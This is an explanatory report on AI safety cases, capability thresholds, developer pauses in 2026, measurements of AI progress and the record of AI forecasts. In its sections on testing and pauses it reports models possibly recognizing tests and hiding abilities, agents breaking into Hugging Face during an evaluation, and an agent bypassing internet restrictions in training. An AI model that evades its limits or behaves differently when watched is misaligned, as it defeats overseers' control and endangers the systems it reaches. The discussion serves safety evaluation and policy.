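An inability argument is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer could use as AI grows more powerful. The developer could argue that its systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (inability), that they could not do so given measures such as monitoring (control), that they behave well even though they could do great harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers judge them safe (deference).

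Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model could not help a criminal gang shut down a hospital's computers. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, starts with risk models, which describe who might cause the harm and how. In this example, a gang with money but no expert hackers would need the model to find a way into the network, reach the important machines unnoticed and lock the files.

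The developer can't attack a real hospital, so it builds a copy of a hospital network on isolated computers and tests the model on proxy tasks there. The testers have to draw out the model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. They give it the tools a gang could buy, let it try many times, and use a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Otherwise, the model may fail only because the testers used it badly.

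If the model fails all 60 attempts, it could still be dangerous. A model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would fail 60 times in a row more than half the time (0.99^60 is 0.55), but a gang that could make 300 independent attempts would have a 95 percent chance of getting in at least once. To be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below some level *x*, testers need about 3/*x* attempts without a success, which means 60 attempts to rule out a rate of 5 percent and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1 percent.

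The developer also needs a margin, because attackers may use the model more cleverly than the testers did. Suppose the attack would take a skilled person 32 hours and the model's time horizon on such work is 4 hours. If better methods could double that to 8 hours, later models need only two more doublings to reach 32. The time left depends on how long a doubling takes:

time left = doubling time × log₂(32 / 8)

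| Horizon doubles every | Time left | Latest start for a precaution that takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 months | in 18 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | in 2 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 2 months ago |

The developer has to test again well before the time left runs out, so annual testing would be too late in the last two rows. If progress speeds up from the rate in the middle row to the rate in the bottom row, a plan that was barely adequate before is already inadequate.

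A developer that follows every step may still end up with a weak argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument based on "red lines", which are abilities the system must not have, but does not claim that such an argument would be sound even for near-term systems.

### What the tests can miss

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

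METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of later evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. Outsiders can therefore sometimes make up for a bad inability argument, but in this case the evidence they needed appeared only after Anthropic had released the model.

Anthropic uses a survey partly because tests have become too easy. If a model completes nearly every task in a test, its score doesn't show how much more the model could do. METR's suite of tasks now has this problem. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a complaint that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, so they did little to rule out a dramatic acceleration. Staff surveys can take the place of these tests, but they are hard to interpret. The median heavy user in one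 survey reported being about twice as productive with the model, but wunan didn't believe it, because people in an earlier METR study had overestimated how much AI helped them.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, that they may have stronger hidden abilities, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger. A sudden change would be especially bad for a policy of waiting, because the margin in the hospital example assumes steady growth.

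That report also no longer relies on inability alone. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that they are unlikely to have severe hidden flaws in their goals, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if they did. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the company has begun to add arguments from trustworthiness and control. Someone who thinks limited ability makes AI safe can accept only part of this case.

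### The thresholds that models reached in 2026

OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. On 1 September, about seven months after it first treated a model as High, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*.

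OpenAI began to release Astra two days later, but it gave the full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Supporters of waiting can call this a success, since the restrictions applied to the dangerous ability while most customers could use everything else. But the rating came late in one respect, because OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, seven weeks earlier.

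Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card, it treated only the lower one as reached.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was harder to apply. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic makes, or expects to make, two years of progress in one, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling each researcher's productivity.

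Anthropic said in its August report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR worked out from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had since crossed it.

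The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the measurement uncertainty. By October, METR's estimate for one combined set of benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Ord suggested part of the rise was a one-off jump from a much larger training run, which would reduce the figure to about 1.4. Honest researchers could therefore put the company on either side of its threshold.

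On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

A threshold based on expectations is better for safety than one based on results, because test scores lag behind the research that produced them. Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative.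 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying that the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report on where the company stood against its own policy.

In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy includes plans to record all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also planned to develop an internal method that would find ways around its safeguards better than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed that goal on 6 October, before it declared the threshold met. At the end of November, Anthropic was still strengthening the protection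 of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers also held back models and training runs several times during the year. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

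On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

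Most of OpenAI's pauses followed something a model had done, whereas a capability threshold measures what a model could do. A developer that watched only its capability scores might have had no reason to stop in September. The year's events therefore support the general idea of waiting for evidence, but they suggest that the evidence has to include how models behave. They also show that a company can stop quickly when it wants to.

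Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had raised its safety and security standards, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and started to move more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

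The research threshold may have had little to do with the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that on 26 October, two weeks before it declared the threshold met, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The author also complains that nobody outside the company can check when training was due to start or when it does start, and that new products kept coming out. The author accepts that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic more clearly lost ground through a longer delay earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said this had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months.

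Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model for research meant to make the next one more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that this gives human researchers time to study the new model, and that safety and security research can still use it. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Researchers can presumably also keep using the previous model to improve the next one, so the wait should slow progress by much less than 14 days per model.

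### Companies that rewrite their own rules

A threshold is useful only if the developer still intends to act on it when a model reaches it. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles severe risks, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that stopping on its own while competitors continued would not make the world safer.

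The argument has some merit. In the earlier table, a halt in one country was never worthwhile, and a halt by one company would achieve even less. But a pledge to pause was supposed to bind the company when pausing would hurt it, as it does under strong competition. A developer that expects to be excused then has promised very little. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise, but thinks people had relied on the promise and will find later ones harder to trust.

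The new policy depends more on disclosure. In a second article on the policy, Mowshowitz describes risk reports every three to six months, a published list of safety goals, and reviews by senior executives and the board before large advances in capability. He calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic also lists stricter measures that the whole industry should take, but says it can't commit to taking them alone.

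Companies also change their thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic planned new protections for a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, as NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported. The present test is whether a model could replace the whole research staff, so a model that could do only the entry-level job would not meet it. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company moved a threshold because it learned something or because its models were getting close. Some changes are probably improvements. Anthropic revised its research threshold in August, three months after METR complained that the company's argument overlooked acceleration short of full automation.

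Laws could take some of these decisions away from the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require tests by the government or licensed outsiders, and to let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses unacceptable risks. He also proposes a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, before a much more capable model can help improve its successor. He still thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

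A legal requirement would address Anthropic's complaint about acting alone, at least among companies under the same law. It would also make waiting for evidence more credible to people who expect danger soon, since a company could not drop the precautions when they became inconvenient. A regulator would still have to decide whether 1.97 was close enough to 2, and would need to see the evidence that Anthropic kept from the public.

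## Measured progress up to late 2026

People who wait for evidence of danger and people who forecast a plateau both have to rely on measurements of how fast AI is improving. In a plateau, time horizons would stay in the same range through several releases, the best score on an index combining many tests would stop rising, and scores on individual tests would stall well below the maximum. New models would also fail on the same open mathematical problems as old ones.

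A complete halt in AI progress is easier to recognise than a slowdown. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's, so one more point may be a small or large gain. Suppose three successive models score 80, 90 and 95 percent on a test. The gain in right answers halves from 10 points to 5, which looks like a slowdown. But the error rate also halves each time, from 20 to 10 to 5 percent, which looks like steady progress. If all three models scored 80 percent, neither measure would show any progress.

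### Time horizons

METR starts with a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, 228 of them since January 2026. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each model then gets six attempts at every task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the next step is to fit a logistic curve to the results. It can be written as

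chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon.

A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

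The first five rows of the table come from the revised estimates METR published in January 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and those for Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
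| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The horizon grew about ninetyfold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, in less than three years. Estimates of its current growth rate depend on where the trend line starts. METR gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. Over a year, those rates would multiply the horizon by 3.6, 7 and 17. METR's previous task suite gave 109 days since 2024, or about tenfold a year, so changing the tasks alone raised the estimated yearly growth from tenfold to seventeenfold.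 None of these figures suggests a plateau, but the exact rate is too uncertain to rely on.

The estimates for 2026 are much less certain. METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model fails half the time, but only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Solving one more of those five raises a model's success rate on tasks that long by 20 percentage points. The human completion times are also less reliable for long tasks, because people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

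The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, slightly below the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so this result alone can't rule out that the newer model was no better. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In the spring of 2026, no one could have told from METR's chart alone whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

METR then made its tests harder. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.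 Williams cites the update for a doubling time of three to four months since 2024.

Models did much worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't show that progress has levelled off, because METR has no earlier scores on the same tasks.

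### The Epoch index and two saturated tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturation by combining many tests. It assumes that a model with capability *C* gets an expected score of

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a test of difficulty *D*, where *a* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three numbers together from many models' results. It can then compare an old model with a new one that never took the same test, as long as other models link the two.

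The formula also shows why scores on a single test can level off while capability keeps rising. If capability rises in equal steps, the scores might go 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent. The last step adds only three points, although the model improved as much as it did when its score rose from 50 to 73 percent.

On this index, the best models have improved faster since 2024. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra gives a score of 167 for that model in September 2026. The top score rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra.

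Epoch AI separately checked four measures for a change of pace and found that three accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared. Those three depend heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed steady improvement without acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training for. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change could be hard to see.

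In March 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best model solved 6.9 percent. They calculated that if the scaling trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40 percent. Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva reached 50 percent with 5.4 × 10^11 parameters. Google had trained it on a large amount of mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took its most common answer across many attempts. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 solved about 95 percent of a sample of the problems.

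GPQA, a test from November 2023, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a web search. GPT-4 got 39 percent, while people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant subject got 65 percent. On 198 of the best questions, o1 got more than three-quarters right in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got about 92 percent in November 2025.

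The calculation for MATH was a careful forecast that progress would stall. Its arithmetic was correct, but the forecast failed because developers changed their methods. That is some reason for caution about similar calculations today, such as the one from Kaplan's scaling law. But neither test can show whether models improved during 2026, because scores were already close to the maximum by then.

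### The proofs of autumn 2026

Open problems in mathematics can't be saturated in this way, and models can't have memorised their solutions. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. The problem is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. On 6 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full Riemann hypothesis. By late November AI had helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

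On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It says where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. On the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports.

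Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. People then only have to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions, and trust the checking software.

The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the Lean language and its mathematics library, certified the proof the next day. Their joint statement covers the classical hypothesis, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalised version. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof passed checks by several independently written programs, and that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the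 checks and found no errors. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz.

There is very little doubt that the proof is correct, but questions remain about credit and understanding. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and nobody fully understands the proof yet. Mathematicians are also still checking a separate 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

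It is the strongest single piece of evidence against a plateau, since no earlier model could do anything like it. It is less clear how much this shows about progress in other work. Alpöge spent about six weeks on the project and steered Claude toward promising approaches, although he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. Proofs are also unusually easy to check. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

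### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public models show AI progress late, because developers use new models internally for months before release. METR got a more direct view by working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

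In findings published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

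The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable choices of analysis, and was 1.4 when every developer's models were included. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. All these ratios depend on the assumption that a point on the index means the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down, which nobody can check. Even the lowest figure, 1.1, would mean that progress had not slowed.

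METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026, and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. On the central estimate, progress became 1.9 times as fast. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would be making Anthropic's research about 1.6 times as productive. This is a substantial gain, but far from fully automated research. Staff told METR that AI still helped mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

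The most important finding for forecasts of a plateau is that METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would seriously obstruct progress over the next 12 months. But METR said its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it was "not confident in our current assessment", as The Indian Express reports.

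Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, including the analysis of the bottlenecks. They have to rely on the judgement of people who saw that evidence, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's estimates had been lower but were rising. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that, in the private version of its August report, Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low, but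 that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

Also in September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind that figure. It measures who does the work, while METR measured the results. The share could keep rising without faster progress if Claude took over tasks that people already did quickly.

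### Reasons for doubt

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to be good evidence about real work. A program can score all of them, and none involves cooperating or competing with anyone else. Few require a model to use a scarce resource sparingly or penalise it for mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. METR accepts much of the first point. In its own studies, it found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work.

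These objections apply most strongly to the claim that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do 16 hours of anybody's job. They apply less to the trend. If artificial tasks make every model look ten times better than it is, the measured rate of improvement is still correct. The trend would mislead only if developers had made models better at artificial tasks without making them better at real ones. That is possible, since reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score.

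Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low standard for software. He was right that the gap between half the time and most of the time is wide. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that, on METR's older suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. The 80 percent horizon had roughly plateaued for a while, but a few months later Mythos Preview's was about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

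Marcus also thinks much of the recent improvement came from connecting models to other software, such as programs that run and check their code, rather than from scaling. If so, that supports his view that language models alone are not enough. But a model that can break into a network with such tools is as dangerous as one that can do it without them.

Data from real work show much shorter horizons and the same direction. Naam puts the 80 percent horizon inside AI companies at about nine minutes for Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes for OpenAI. The share of harder research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose quickly, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these estimates:

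| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could manage at the March success rate more than doubled in seven months. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the result would be misleading if researchers had started giving the agents easier tasks of the same length. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

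People's estimates of their own productivity are the weakest evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this figure very little weight because people had answered without much thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a survey METR published in May, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates can be. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

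METR tried to repeat that experiment with newer tools, using ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The results were hard to interpret because the sample no longer represented the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR warned that the speed-up among those left out could be much higher. The new result therefore can't replace the old one, even though the old one is out of date.

Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A better test is whether the finished product improves. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further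 1 percent improvement now costs about $2,500 in human work. With a budget of up to $10,000 per run, Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a 1.5 percent improvement and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At METR's estimated price, $10,000 of human work would produce an improvement of about 4 percent.

That is a poor result for agents working alone, and good evidence that they could not yet replace researchers. Two older models in the same test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. The contest therefore supports those who doubted the agents' usefulness, but it also shows that the newer generation of models improved on the previous one.

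The clearest evidence of acceleration comes from a single company, Anthropic. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could see a jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Naam says Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. If extra spending is responsible, progress would slow when spending did, which is consistent with the argument from commercial failure.

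### When a plateau would become visible

These doubts are about how fast AI is improving and how useful it is, not whether it is still improving. Horizons, the Epoch index, OpenAI's internal results and the autumn's proofs have different weaknesses, but all show newer models doing things that older ones could not. A general plateau had not begun by the autumn of 2026. Someone could still argue that models have stalled at judgement, which METR has only begun to measure, but that would be a much narrower claim.

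A later plateau remains possible, and the data might give little warning of it. Suppose that horizons grow along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling *K*, with a doubling time of four months while they are far below it. At a horizon of *h*, the doubling time is

4 months / (1 − *h*/*K*)

When the horizon reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time is about 4.4 months, a change far too small for METR to detect. The doubling time reaches eight months only when the horizon is half of the ceiling. METR reports no sign of slowing so far, but notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

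Measurement noise could hide even a sudden halt in progress. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end, a gap equal to about 15 months of progress at that rate. Longer tasks should narrow such intervals, and the Epoch index would probably show a halt sooner. METR's view that a major bottleneck is unlikely within 12 months is the best available guide to the near future, but METR has little confidence in it, and it doesn't extend to 2028.

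## The record of forecasts on both sides

METR's guess about bottlenecks covers only the next 12 months. Claims about what AI will or won't do in the 2030s rely on longer forecasts. People have made such forecasts since 1950, so there is a record to check.

### Early promises and early denials

The best-known early forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, expected ten scientists to make significant progress on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating AI within a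 generation.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that AGI would arrive in 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040, so his estimate of the time remaining had grown from 22 years to 41. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong and two colleagues conclude from five case studies, including the Dartmouth conference, that experts are generally overconfident.

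Confident claims about what AI could not do also did badly. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might tell its opponent that it would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. The following year, GPT-4 could answer questions about such situations.

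Each of these failures refutes a claim about one ability, and someone who thinks AGI is impossible can move on to another. Unlike a dated forecast, the claim that AGI will never be built can be proved wrong only by building it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, suggest asking what observations such a claim allows. Their example is Bruce Edmonds, who argued from a mathematical theorem that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. His conclusion doesn't rule out AI, because it still allows a program to beat every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

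### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The dates varied so widely that gaps of 50 years between experts were common. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. That distance is convenient for a researcher, because the work seems relevant but nobody can prove the forecast wrong until late in the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

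The study is best known for finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. That finding came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala apparently misread a column recording how each forecaster had reached a date as a record of who was an expert. A journalist who relied on experts' opinions counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AGI, did not. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

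| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each is small. People who work on AGI are the most optimistic, perhaps because they know the most. But AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published, and that optimists are more likely to become experts. Few people would devote a career to AGI if they thought it was 200 years away.

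There is some evidence that publication matters. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, but hardly anyone quotes them. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as one prediction.

### Why forecasters learn so little

Experts tend to judge well when they do the same task repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but someone who predicts AGI in 20 years may wait that long for a single result. Armstrong and Sotala note that forecasters can improve their chances by splitting the problem into parts or making interim predictions, and that surprisingly many don't.

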